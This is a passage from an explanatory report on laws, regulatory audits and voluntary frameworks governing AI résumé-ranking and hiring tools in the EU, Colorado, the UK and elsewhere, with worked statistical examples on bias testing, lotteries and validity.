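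An employer now has a legal way to test its ranker by ethnicity, but too few applicants may disclose their ethnicity for the test to be reliable. Suppose a tenth of applicants belong to an ethnic minority, half of all applicants disclose their ethnicity, and the ranker passes 24% of minority applicants and 30% of the rest, an impact ratio of 0.80. To have an 80% chance of detecting this gap at the usual 5% significance level, the employer would need about 490 minority applicants who had disclosed their ethnicity, or nearly 10,000 applicants in total. Few employers receive that many for one job, so the change probably helps vendors and very large employers most.

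An employer must also delete the data once the bias is corrected, but it should test again when the vendor updates the model. It may then have to ask a new group of applicants for their data, which would make it harder to tell whether a change in the results came from the model or the people. Article 4a does not require anyone to look for bias, although vendors of high-risk tools will have to do so under their data duty.

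### Colorado's first law

Colorado's 2024 AI Act resembled the EU's. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems, run a risk management programme, carry out impact assessments and report discrimination to the attorney general. Companies fought these duties hardest. The law firm Venable calls them "exceedingly broad" in *Colorado's New AI Law* (2026).

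Governor Jared Polis had doubts about the law when he signed it and publicly asked legislators to revisit it. They then deadlocked repeatedly, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026). One proposal that failed in August 2025 would have made vendors and users jointly liable, so a victim could have recovered the whole loss from either. President Trump added to the pressure in December 2025 by ordering the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

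In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to stop the law, which was due to start on 30 June. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April. On 14 May Polis signed a replacement based largely on the proposals of a working group he had convened. The 2024 law never took effect, so there is no evidence on whether its duties would have improved hiring tools.

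### What the replacement keeps

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* drops the duty of care, the risk programme and the impact assessments. It applies when software "materially influences" a decision about employment or another listed subject, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. Software that only summarises or organises information for a human reader is exempt if it produces no score, recommendation or similar inference. An employer could therefore have a language model summarise every résumé without telling anyone, although an applicant can lose an interview because the summary leaves out a qualification.

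Vendors have to tell employers what the tool is for, what kinds of data they trained it on and what its known limits are. They also have to announce updates likely to affect its results, so employers no longer need to negotiate for that information in a contract. Vendors and employers must keep records for at least three years, which is long enough for a predictive study if the employer includes the scores.

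Before using the software, an employer must give notice, which can be a prominent link near the application form. If the software influences a rejection, the employer has 30 days to send the applicant a plain description of the decision and the software's role in it. The applicant can then ask for the tool's name, version and maker, and for the types and sources of the data it used. Most people in the *Mobley* case could not find out these facts.

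The applicant can also have wrong data corrected, though this right excludes scores and predictions. If a parser dropped three years of experience from a résumé, the applicant can have the work history corrected. But, as under the credit-report theory in *Kistler v. Eightfold*, an applicant whose record is accurate has little to dispute. The applicant can also ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training and the power to change the decision, and must look at the underlying evidence rather than simply default to the software's output.

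Vendors can be liable under Colorado's discrimination laws for intended uses of their products, in proportion to their share of the fault. A contract cannot make the employer pay for the vendor's discrimination, or the vendor pay for the employer's. The replacement law gives applicants no new right to sue, so only the attorney general can enforce the notices and reviews. Companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement begins.

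### The attorney general's rules

The statute is unclear about when a score has influenced a decision. On 19 November 2026 the attorney general adopted rules that presume influence if the employer reviewed the score before or while deciding. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, describes an example from the rules. A hiring manager sees every candidate's score, but also looks at work samples and interviews them all. The rules presume that the score mattered, but the manager can rebut this with evidence of the independent review. A manager who hires the top-ranked candidate without looking at anything else cannot rebut the presumption.

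Useful evidence includes the time the manager had, the manager's expertise and authority, and cases in which the employer overrode the software. Counting overrides as evidence may encourage employers to override the software for legal advantage even if doing so makes their hiring worse, as it seems to have done in *Discretion in Hiring*. A safer course is to accept that the law applies and send the notices.

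An applicant who asks for more information should get it within 15 days. The employer must confirm a request for human review within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and it may not use AI in the review. According to Staney, the rules were not yet final in early December, and the court order in xAI's case prevents enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules.

An earlier draft from August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would have required an employer to give the principal reasons for a rejection, disclose any score behind them and identify the data used. A reference to "internal standards" would not have been enough. In one of the draft's examples, an automated score counts as much as the interviewers' scores, and the employer has to tell the applicant so. The same equal weighting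 would exempt the tool from New York City's law.

Business groups thought the revised October draft still went too far. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that the presumption should be narrower and that companies should have at least a year to prepare. He also objected that the state had published no cost estimate. EPIC, the group that had complained about HireVue, and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules.

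### One employer under both laws

Suppose the insurer from the earlier sections buys a résumé ranker in 2028 and uses it in Dublin and Denver. Colorado's law largely exempts the business of insurance, but not insurers' hiring.

| Stage | Dublin | Denver |
|---|---|---|
| Before purchase | The vendor tests the ranker, documents it and declares that it complies | The vendor describes its uses, training data and known limits |
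| Before ranking | The insurer tells applicants about the ranker and trains someone to oversee it | The insurer posts a notice |
| During use | The insurer follows the instructions, monitors the ranker and reports serious problems | The insurer keeps records |
| After a rejection | The insurer explains the decision if the applicant asks | The insurer sends a description without being asked |
| If the applicant objects | The applicant can complain to the authorities | The insurer corrects wrong data and offers human review where reasonable |

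Suppose an update makes the ranker misread two-column résumés. In Dublin, the vendor's testing or the insurer's monitoring should catch the fault. In Denver, a rejected applicant might request the data, notice that a job is missing and get a review. The review would help that applicant, but nobody would have to check whether others had the same problem.

If the update instead lowered every woman's score by two points, no applicant in Denver could discover this from an individual explanation, because each woman's data would be correct and her low score would look plausible. Only a comparison of many women's and men's scores would reveal the fault. The Dublin vendor has to look for such bias, but Colorado's notice law doesn't require anyone to make the comparison, although ordinary discrimination law gives the insurer a reason to.

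Human review in Denver would take little staff time but would often come late. If the insurer rejected 2,000 people there and 5% asked for a review, 100 reviews of 20 minutes each would take about 33 hours. But the insurer can wait 30 days to send the notice and take another 45 to complete the review. At PSG, the whole hiring process took about three weeks. An employer with one vacancy would probably have filled it by the time the review ended, though an insurer that recruits call-centre agents all year could offer a wrongly rejected applicant the next opening.

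Reviewing a ranking is also harder than reviewing a pass mark. A reviewer can see that an applicant is qualified, but has to compare the application with those that ranked higher to say that the applicant deserved one of 60 interviews.

### Connecticut, Illinois and California

Since October 2026, Connecticut employers have had to disclose whether AI contributed to mass layoffs, and a notice law for hiring tools is still to come, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, or from using postcodes as a proxy for protected groups, and has required them to give notice when they use AI in hiring. California's employment discrimination rules make evidence of bias testing relevant in court, which gives employers a reason to test. Its privacy rules on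 automated decisions start on 1 January 2027, the same day as Colorado's law (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The privacy rules apply only to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions, a threshold that the technology trade association CCIA (2026) wanted Colorado to move towards. If a recruiter reads the applications alongside the scores, Colorado's law might cover the scoring tool even though California's privacy rules do not.

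### Regulating the tool or informing the applicant

The main argument for the European design is that the worst faults of hiring algorithms are visible only in aggregate. Selective labels, biased training data and low validity affect thousands of people slightly or invisibly. The vendor is best placed to find these faults and can fix them for all its customers at once. Applicants benefit even if they never complain, which matters because so few people in New York City complained about missing audits.

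However, the Act's design depends heavily on the vendor's honesty and competence. The vendor judges its own risks, chooses how to measure accuracy and checks its own compliance, and applicants will not see most of the paperwork. A small company may spend its money on documents and have little left for a proper validation study. The Act does not clearly require such a study, so the company could comply fully and still sell a ranker that predicts job performance no better than years of experience does. Technical standards could close this gap by requiring vendors to validate their tools against a job-related criterion, which would improve hiring more than most of the Act's other duties.

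Colorado's design costs less and requires less expertise. It gives applicants facts that neither New York's audits nor the *Mobley* lawsuit has reliably provided, and an applicant who learns that software scored their application can bring a discrimination claim under existing law. Employers may also think harder about whether they need a tool if they have to describe its role to everyone they reject.

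But it leaves most of the work of finding errors to people who have just lost a job opportunity and see only their own case. Thornhill, in a comment on the rules that appears in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, argues that a right to review is of little use unless people can identify the grounds of the decision and investigate what may be wrong with them. Even good explanations would not reveal that a tool predicts performance poorly for everyone.

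Enforcement may be the weakest part of Colorado's law. Legislators gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the law would take up two fifths of one employee's time. That employee's work would cover housing, lending, insurance, health care, education and public benefits as well as hiring.

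## Frameworks that employers and vendors adopt themselves

Colorado has few staff to enforce its law, and the EU's requirements for hiring tools have not taken effect, so for now employers and vendors mostly decide for themselves how thoroughly to check their software. Researchers, government departments and standards bodies have written frameworks to help them. Following a framework takes staff time and money, so an employer needs to know what evidence the work will produce and whether it leads to better hiring.

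### Four obstacles and three remedies

*Artificial Intelligence in Human Resources Management* (Yakubovich, Tambe and Cappelli, 2019) names four obstacles to using data science in HR: the complexity of HR outcomes, small datasets, accountability for fairness and legality, and employees' reactions to decisions made by software. *AI*, Fakori's summary for business readers, traces some of the article's insights to a 2018 workshop with the heads of workforce analytics at 20 large American companies.

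An employer that distrusts supervisors' ratings could use a more objective outcome, such as dismissals for poor performance, as Fakori suggests. But ESSEC Knowledge's *Artificial Intelligence in HR Management*, from Yakubovich's business school, warns that dismissals are rare and that algorithms predict rare outcomes badly. If the insurer hires 300 agents a year and dismisses 2% of them, a year's data contain six examples. ESSEC Knowledge advises employers to stop looking for a perfect measure, choose a reasonable one and stick with it.

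Yakubovich and colleagues propose three remedies: causal reasoning, randomisation and experiments, and employee contribution.

Causal reasoning means asking why a characteristic should affect performance before letting a model use it. The less data an employer has, the more it needs this reasoning. In the earlier regression, 20 meaningless features appeared to explain 41% of the variation in performance among 50 agents. Three meaningless features would appear to explain only about 6% (3/49). An insurer that limits its model to a few features its supervisors can justify is less likely to mistake chance for a pattern, and it can more easily explain the result to a rejected applicant.

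Supervisors can also give reasons for using features that do not matter, so their theories need testing. Fakori reports that Google runs randomised experiments on questions such as how many interviews each candidate should have. Ordinary records could be misleading, because a company may give extra interviews to candidates it is unsure about, and those candidates might do worse in the job even if the extra interviews helped. Assigning the number of interviews at random removes this problem.

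### A lottery among near-equals

ESSEC Knowledge recommends choosing at random between strong candidates with similar scores. In its example, an algorithm rates one candidate an 80% match and another a 90% match, a gap that measurement error and bias could explain.

How much performance an employer loses by using a lottery depends on how well the scores predict performance. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of ten points and a validity coefficient of 0.30. The candidate with 90% would then be expected to perform 0.3 standard deviations better than the candidate with 80%, but would actually perform better only about 59% of the time. Tossing a coin between them, instead of hiring the higher scorer, would lower expected performance by 0.15 standard deviations on average. If they were two points apart, the higher scorer would perform better about 52% of the time, and a coin toss would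 lower expected performance by only 0.03 standard deviations. A ten-point gap therefore seems too wide for a lottery, while a two-point gap is close to a tie.

An employer can limit the lottery to applicants near the cut-off. Suppose 600 people apply to the insurer for 60 posts. It hires the top 30 and draws the other 30 by lot from the next 60. The expected gain in performance is 0.50 standard deviations, only slightly below the 0.53 from hiring the top 60, and about 15 people get jobs they would not have got under a strict ranking.

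Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Position*, argue that fairness often requires such randomness when jobs are scarce and nobody can tell who deserves them most. One of their concerns is systemic exclusion, the kind of repeated rejection seen at pymetrics. If ten employers use the same ranking and cut-off, an applicant who falls just below the cut-off is rejected by all ten. If each employer instead held its own draw with even odds, the applicant's chance of being rejected by all ten would be about 1 in 1,000.

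There are good objections to a lottery. A small difference in scores is still some evidence, so the higher scorer can fairly complain about losing to chance. The lottery also has its own cutoff, so the applicant ranked 91st misses the insurer's draw as narrowly as the one ranked 61st would have missed the original list. A draw does not correct a biased score either. If the software marks every woman down by five points, fewer women will get into the draw.

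Applicants' reactions are also uncertain. ESSEC Knowledge cites research in which employees considered random processes fair for deciding complex and uncertain outcomes, but rejected applicants may feel differently. The employer could at least truthfully tell an applicant who lost the draw that their score was high enough to enter it and that other people were selected.

The insurer would learn little from the lottery about people with low scores, because everyone in it ranks in the top 15%. To learn more about them, the insurer would have to admit some applicants from much further down the ranking, as in the exploration methods described earlier.

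### What employees can contribute

Employees resent some decisions more when software makes them. In an example that Knowledge at Wharton discusses with Cappelli, an algorithm schedules an employee to work two Saturdays in a row. A supervisor who had drawn up the rota could apologise and promise to make up for it the following week. When an algorithm draws it up, the supervisor can do neither, and the employee has nobody to complain to.

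Yakubovich and colleagues want the people an algorithm affects to help develop it through a formal process, so that they can agree on how to use it. Cappelli recommends starting with low-stakes uses, such as suggesting training courses. He and Tambe had also heard of companies that choose vendors through a kind of council, so that the performance management staff cannot buy a system whose data the hiring staff cannot use. This would help prevent the problem of separate datasets.

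In hiring, however, the people with the most at stake are applicants, who do not yet work for the company and have no seat on its council. An employer could ask recent hires about the process, but the process worked in their favor. Openness also has a drawback. Fakori notes that some applicants work out how an algorithm scores them and change their interview answers accordingly.

All three remedies depend on senior managers, who have to make departments share data and allow experiments. The evidence they require is strong because it comes from the employer's own jobs and applicants. Randomised experiments like those at PSG and at Cowgill's company can evaluate one tool, but they do not establish whether employers that adopt the whole approach hire better people.

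### An audit of data, model and development

An employer can experiment with a vendor's product without knowing how it works, but finding some faults requires that knowledge. According to Fakori's article, HireVue trained its algorithms on clients' top performers. A HireVue representative replied in the comments that since 2013 the company had used employees at every level of performance. The response to that comment was that the claim came from a Wall Street Journal report. HireVue's training data matter for the same reason as those at pymetrics, yet researchers who specialise in the subject had to rely on a newspaper for information about the data.

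Kazim, Koshiyama and colleagues (2021), in *Systematizing Audit in Algorithmic Recruitment*, set out what an auditor with inside access should examine.

| Stage | What the auditor checks | A question about a résumé ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Protected characteristics or proxies among the inputs; accuracy and group differences in the outputs; the effect of adding noise or removing features | Does the score change if the résumé has a different layout? |
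| Model | The type of model, its settings and its objective; signs of overfitting | Does it work on people outside the training data? |
| Development | The design, training routine and documentation; the reasons for using each feature; the timing of adverse impact checks | Why does it use commuting distance? |

The auditor assesses the system for bias, transparency, robustness and privacy. Fixing one problem can make another worse. For instance, a vendor that deletes data on applicants' ethnicity to protect their privacy can no longer calculate impact ratios by ethnicity.

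An auditor's access to a system can range from "white-box", which means seeing nearly everything the developer sees, to "black-box", which means observing the system only indirectly. Kazim and colleagues recommend a high level of access for recruitment because the risks are high. This requires the vendor to open its code, data and records to the auditor, so an employer that wants such an audit should probably make it a condition of the purchase.

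Some of their advice on risk is doubtful. They rate a simple filter at the start of hiring as probably low-risk and a tool that decides who gets a final interview as riskier. But if a filter cuts 1,000 applicants to 100 and the later stages cut those to ten, the filter makes 900 of the 990 rejections, and perhaps nobody will look at those 900 applications again.

One of Kazim and colleagues' six measures of bias, the equal opportunity difference, can also hide discrimination. It compares how often the software passes suitable people from each group, and auditors may use manual screening to decide who is suitable. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply, and 100 of each could do the job well, but recruiters screening by hand recognise all 100 suitable men and only 50 of the suitable women. If the software passes 80 of those 100 men, 40 of those 50 women and nobody else, it has passed 80% of the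 recognised candidates in each group, so the measure shows no bias. Yet it has passed 40% of all the men who applied and 20% of all the women, an impact ratio of 0.50.

Kazim and colleagues do not report a trial of their framework. After the pymetrics audit, adverse impact was found only in the results for real applicants, so an audit needs to include those results too. It should also measure accuracy against job performance.

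### Nine principles from task-technology fit

Many lists of principles for AI concentrate on ethics, but a fair and well-documented tool can still be useless. In *Beyond aversion* (2025), Strohmeier, Becker and Scheer-Weller tried to derive a more complete list from task-technology fit, the theory that people use a technology more and perform better with it when it suits their task.

They reasoned that machine learning is technically difficult, that HR decisions involve complex and conflicting goals, and that those decisions can affect people for years. A suitable system therefore has to meet methodical, managerial and ethical requirements, and they chose three principles for each. The theory does not determine which principles to choose, so they justified their choice with their own arguments. They then examined 126 systems for HR decisions, published from 2015 to late 2024, to see how thoroughly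 the developers had evaluated each principle.

| Principle | Question for the insurer | Most common treatment in the 126 publications |
|---|---|---|
| Veracity | Are the training data correct and complete? | No evaluation |
| Accuracy | Does the model make few errors on test data? | Test on a representative sample |
| Validity | Can anyone explain the patterns it relies on? | No evaluation |
| Relevancy | Does it help with a real decision? | Argument without a test |
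| Quality | Are its decisions at least as good as a recruiter's? | Claim or argument without a test |
| Efficiency | Do the benefits justify the cost? | Claim or argument without a test |
| Fairness | Does it avoid discrimination? | No evaluation |
| Transparency | Can the people concerned understand it? | No evaluation |
| Accountability | Can somebody justify and correct its decisions? | No evaluation in any publication |

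A third of the publications did not test even accuracy representatively. Strohmeier and colleagues found explicit ethical problems in 27 publications, such as selecting applicants by age, religion or military service (which can indicate gender). But only 12 of the 126 systems were working applications, and the rest were concepts or trained models. The review is therefore better evidence of academic habits than of commercial products.

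The managerial principles are a useful addition because they give an employer grounds to reject a personality score that is fair and accurate but hardly helps anyone choose a call-centre agent. The principle of accountability goes beyond transparency by requiring someone to answer for the decision to accept a vendor's error rate, even if the vendor has disclosed it. Strohmeier and colleagues describe how a recruiter could blame the managers who approved a tool, the managers could blame the vendor, and the vendor its developers.

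Strohmeier and colleagues use "validity" to mean that a model relies on patterns with a causal explanation, which differs from the validity coefficient. They imagine a company where mistreatment by managers leads employees both to drink and to perform badly. A model would learn that drinkers perform badly, but they consider this pattern unsuitable for prediction even if it remains stable. That seems too strict as a statistical claim, because a stable pattern can predict without being causal. It makes more sense as a rule for hiring, because an employer using the model would reject people who drink for other reasons, and the pattern could disappear once the company replaced the bad managers.

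Strohmeier and colleagues want employers to reject a system that violates any of the nine principles, but they do not set thresholds. They suggest comparing the system with the best available alternative instead of demanding perfection. By that standard, a ranker with a validity coefficient of 0.31 is better than an unstructured interview (0.19) but worse than a structured one (0.42), so the result depends on whether the employer can afford structured interviews for every applicant.

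Developers, senior managers and the HR staff who use the system would do the work, and the evidence would ideally come from tests on representative cases. Strohmeier and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether their principles lead to better decisions. Their review shows only that researchers can use the principles as a checklist.

### Britain's advice to buyers

Employers also have to work out which laws apply. In the UK government's *AI Barometer Part 3* (2021), an expert panel named unclear governance as the greatest barrier to responsible innovation in recruitment and workforce management. Developers and employers had to apply data protection, equality, employment and human rights law together, and much of that law depends on court decisions. One recruitment software developer said that without clear governance, "we need to be detectives in case law". The panel thought that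 small companies spent proportionally more on this work.

The panel also described an opaque market in which many vendors refused outside scrutiny, citing commercial confidentiality. It ranked the barriers by expert opinion, not by counting failed projects. A lack of technological skills came up most often in Wójcik's review of HR research.

In March 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published *Responsible AI in Recruitment*, voluntary guidance for employers that buy such tools. It advises employers to define the problem and decide who will be accountable before they approach vendors. They should then ask the vendor about its training data, the tool's known limits and its accuracy for different groups. Before launch, they should pilot the tool with staff and job seekers from different backgrounds. After launch, they should repeat the tests regularly and give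 applicants a way to report problems.

DSIT illustrates the advice with invented cases. In one, a vendor says its interview transcription tool gets 97% of words right for native English speakers. The buyer asks for a test that includes non-native speakers and sets a minimum of 90%, the accuracy of its human transcribers. The tool achieves 95%, so the buyer goes ahead.

This test could miss the problem it was supposed to find. If native speakers supplied 80% of the words and the tool was 97% accurate for them, its accuracy for everyone else was

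(0.95 − 0.80 × 0.97) / 0.20 = 87%.

That is below the buyer's minimum. The buyer should have required 90% for each group separately, with further checks for people with unusual speech, such as D.K.

In another case, a bias audit suggests that a résumé screener may disadvantage disabled applicants. The buyer keeps the screener but has people review the applications of anyone who declares a disability. As with captions for recorded interviews, the buyer should offer human review to every applicant.

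DSIT's questions about "accuracy and scientific validity" do not mention job performance, so an employer should also ask whether the tool has been validated against it. The guidance gives no results from employers that followed it. Its advice to pilot a tool is sensible, but a short pilot can reveal confusing instructions and large errors much more easily than poor prediction of job performance.

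### The regulator's audits of vendors

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), audited several vendors of sourcing, screening and selection tools, with their consent, between August 2023 and May 2024. The audits produced 296 recommendations and 42 advisory notes, according to Hunton's *UK ICO publishes report on audit of AI recruitment tools*.

According to the ICO (2024), some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. Others guessed candidates' gender or ethnicity from their names. Some collected far more personal information than they needed and kept it indefinitely, building large databases of potential candidates without their knowledge.

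Simmons & Simmons' *AI in recruitment* reports that the vendors had usually tested accuracy but had no common measure or threshold. One vendor's standard was "at least better than random", which a nearly useless tool with a validity coefficient of 0.02 would meet. Another vendor may have trained and tested its tool on the same data, which would have hidden problems with accuracy and bias.

The vendors accepted all the recommendations in full or in part, and the ICO later confirmed that they had carried out the recommended actions. This is better evidence of change than most voluntary frameworks have. But the ICO did not report whether applicants fared better afterwards or whether the tools chose better employees. Vendors that agree to an audit may also be more careful than those that refuse. The audits left out generative AI and tools that process biometric data, according to Inside Privacy's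 *ICO audit on AI recruitment tools*, so they provide little evidence about using language models to screen résumés.

Some vendors had guessed candidates' gender or ethnicity, and the ICO told them to ask candidates directly. Asking should produce more accurate records for the people who answer, but it will also leave gaps, as it did at pymetrics.

### Employers that do not know they automate

SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* (2026) reports that in June 2025 the ICO made automated decisions in recruitment one of its main concerns and promised to examine large employers and recruitment platforms. Parliament had meanwhile made such decisions easier through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, according to Business News Wales' *ICO Report Highlights Safeguards for Automated Decision-Making in Hiring Process* (2026).

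The ICO spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and published its findings on 31 March 2026. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports its conclusion that many employers with automated recruitment were probably making decisions without meaningful human involvement. Technology's Legal Edge's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026) explains that many did not recognise this and so lacked the necessary safeguards, such as telling applicants about the automated decisions and monitoring for bias.

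Because a recruiter still chooses everyone who is hired, a company can easily but wrongly believe that people make its hiring decisions, even if nobody has considered the applicants the software rejected.

The ICO also thinks employers can rarely rely on applicants' consent, because people may fear that refusing will end their application. According to the law firm Wiggin, the ICO suggests relying on the employer's "legitimate interests" instead, in which case the employer should consider writing an assessment to justify the processing.

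The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* describes these findings as coming from voluntary engagement, not an audit or investigation. They therefore cannot show how common the problem is among British employers. The ICO published draft guidance at the same time and signalled that it might take enforcement action. It has legal powers that publishers of voluntary frameworks lack, so an employer that ignores its advice takes a real risk.

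### Adapting general risk standards

DSIT also refers employers to general standards for managing AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework divides managing AI risk into four functions. It applies to any kind of AI, so an employer has to supply the details about hiring.

| NIST function | General task | For the insurer's résumé ranker |
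|---|---|---|
| Govern | Set policies and assign responsibility | Name a manager who can switch the ranker off |
| Map | Describe the purpose, the setting and the people it could harm | List the jobs, the likely applicants and the point at which a low score means rejection |
| Measure | Test and track the risks | Calculate the validity coefficient and each job's impact ratios, and count errors in reading résumés |
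| Manage | Decide which risks to act on, and act | Return to the old version if an update fails the tests |

The hardest decisions are about what to measure (third row). NIST leaves that choice to the user, so an employer could follow the framework and measure only speed and cost. The professional standards of personnel psychologists are a better guide to what evidence a hiring tool needs.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, sets requirements for how a company manages its AI. The company needs a policy, defined responsibilities, risk and impact assessments, internal audits and a process for correcting faults. An outside body can certify that the company meets the standard, which NIST's framework does not provide for. A related document, ISO/IEC 23894, gives guidance on managing risk but does not lead to a certificate.

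A certificate would show the insurer that a vendor has procedures for finding and fixing problems. It would not guarantee that the ranker predicts performance, because the standard sets no minimum validity coefficient or impact ratio. The insurer should check that the certificate covers the product it is buying, then ask for the test results those procedures produced. If the vendor has only pooled figures, the insurer still needs results for its own jobs.

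### Testing the frameworks themselves

Comparing companies that adopt these standards with companies that do not is a hard way to learn whether the standards improve hiring, because the adopters may be larger, employ more psychologists or have been more careful from the start. Jabarian argues similarly in Poets&Quants for Execs' *AI Did The Job Interview. The Results Shocked Everyone* that a firm that has not randomised its adoption of AI does not know whether AI caused the effect it sees.

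A vendor with many clients could test part of a framework by randomising which clients receive it first. It might send half of them a quarterly report on adverse impact and early turnover in each job, with advice on what to change, and start sending the same reports to the others a year later. If the reports helped, the first group should have fewer jobs with adverse impact than the second by the end of the year, and its new employees should stay at least as long. The trial would need even more applicants than a test like PSG's, because applicants to the same employer tend to have similar outcomes.
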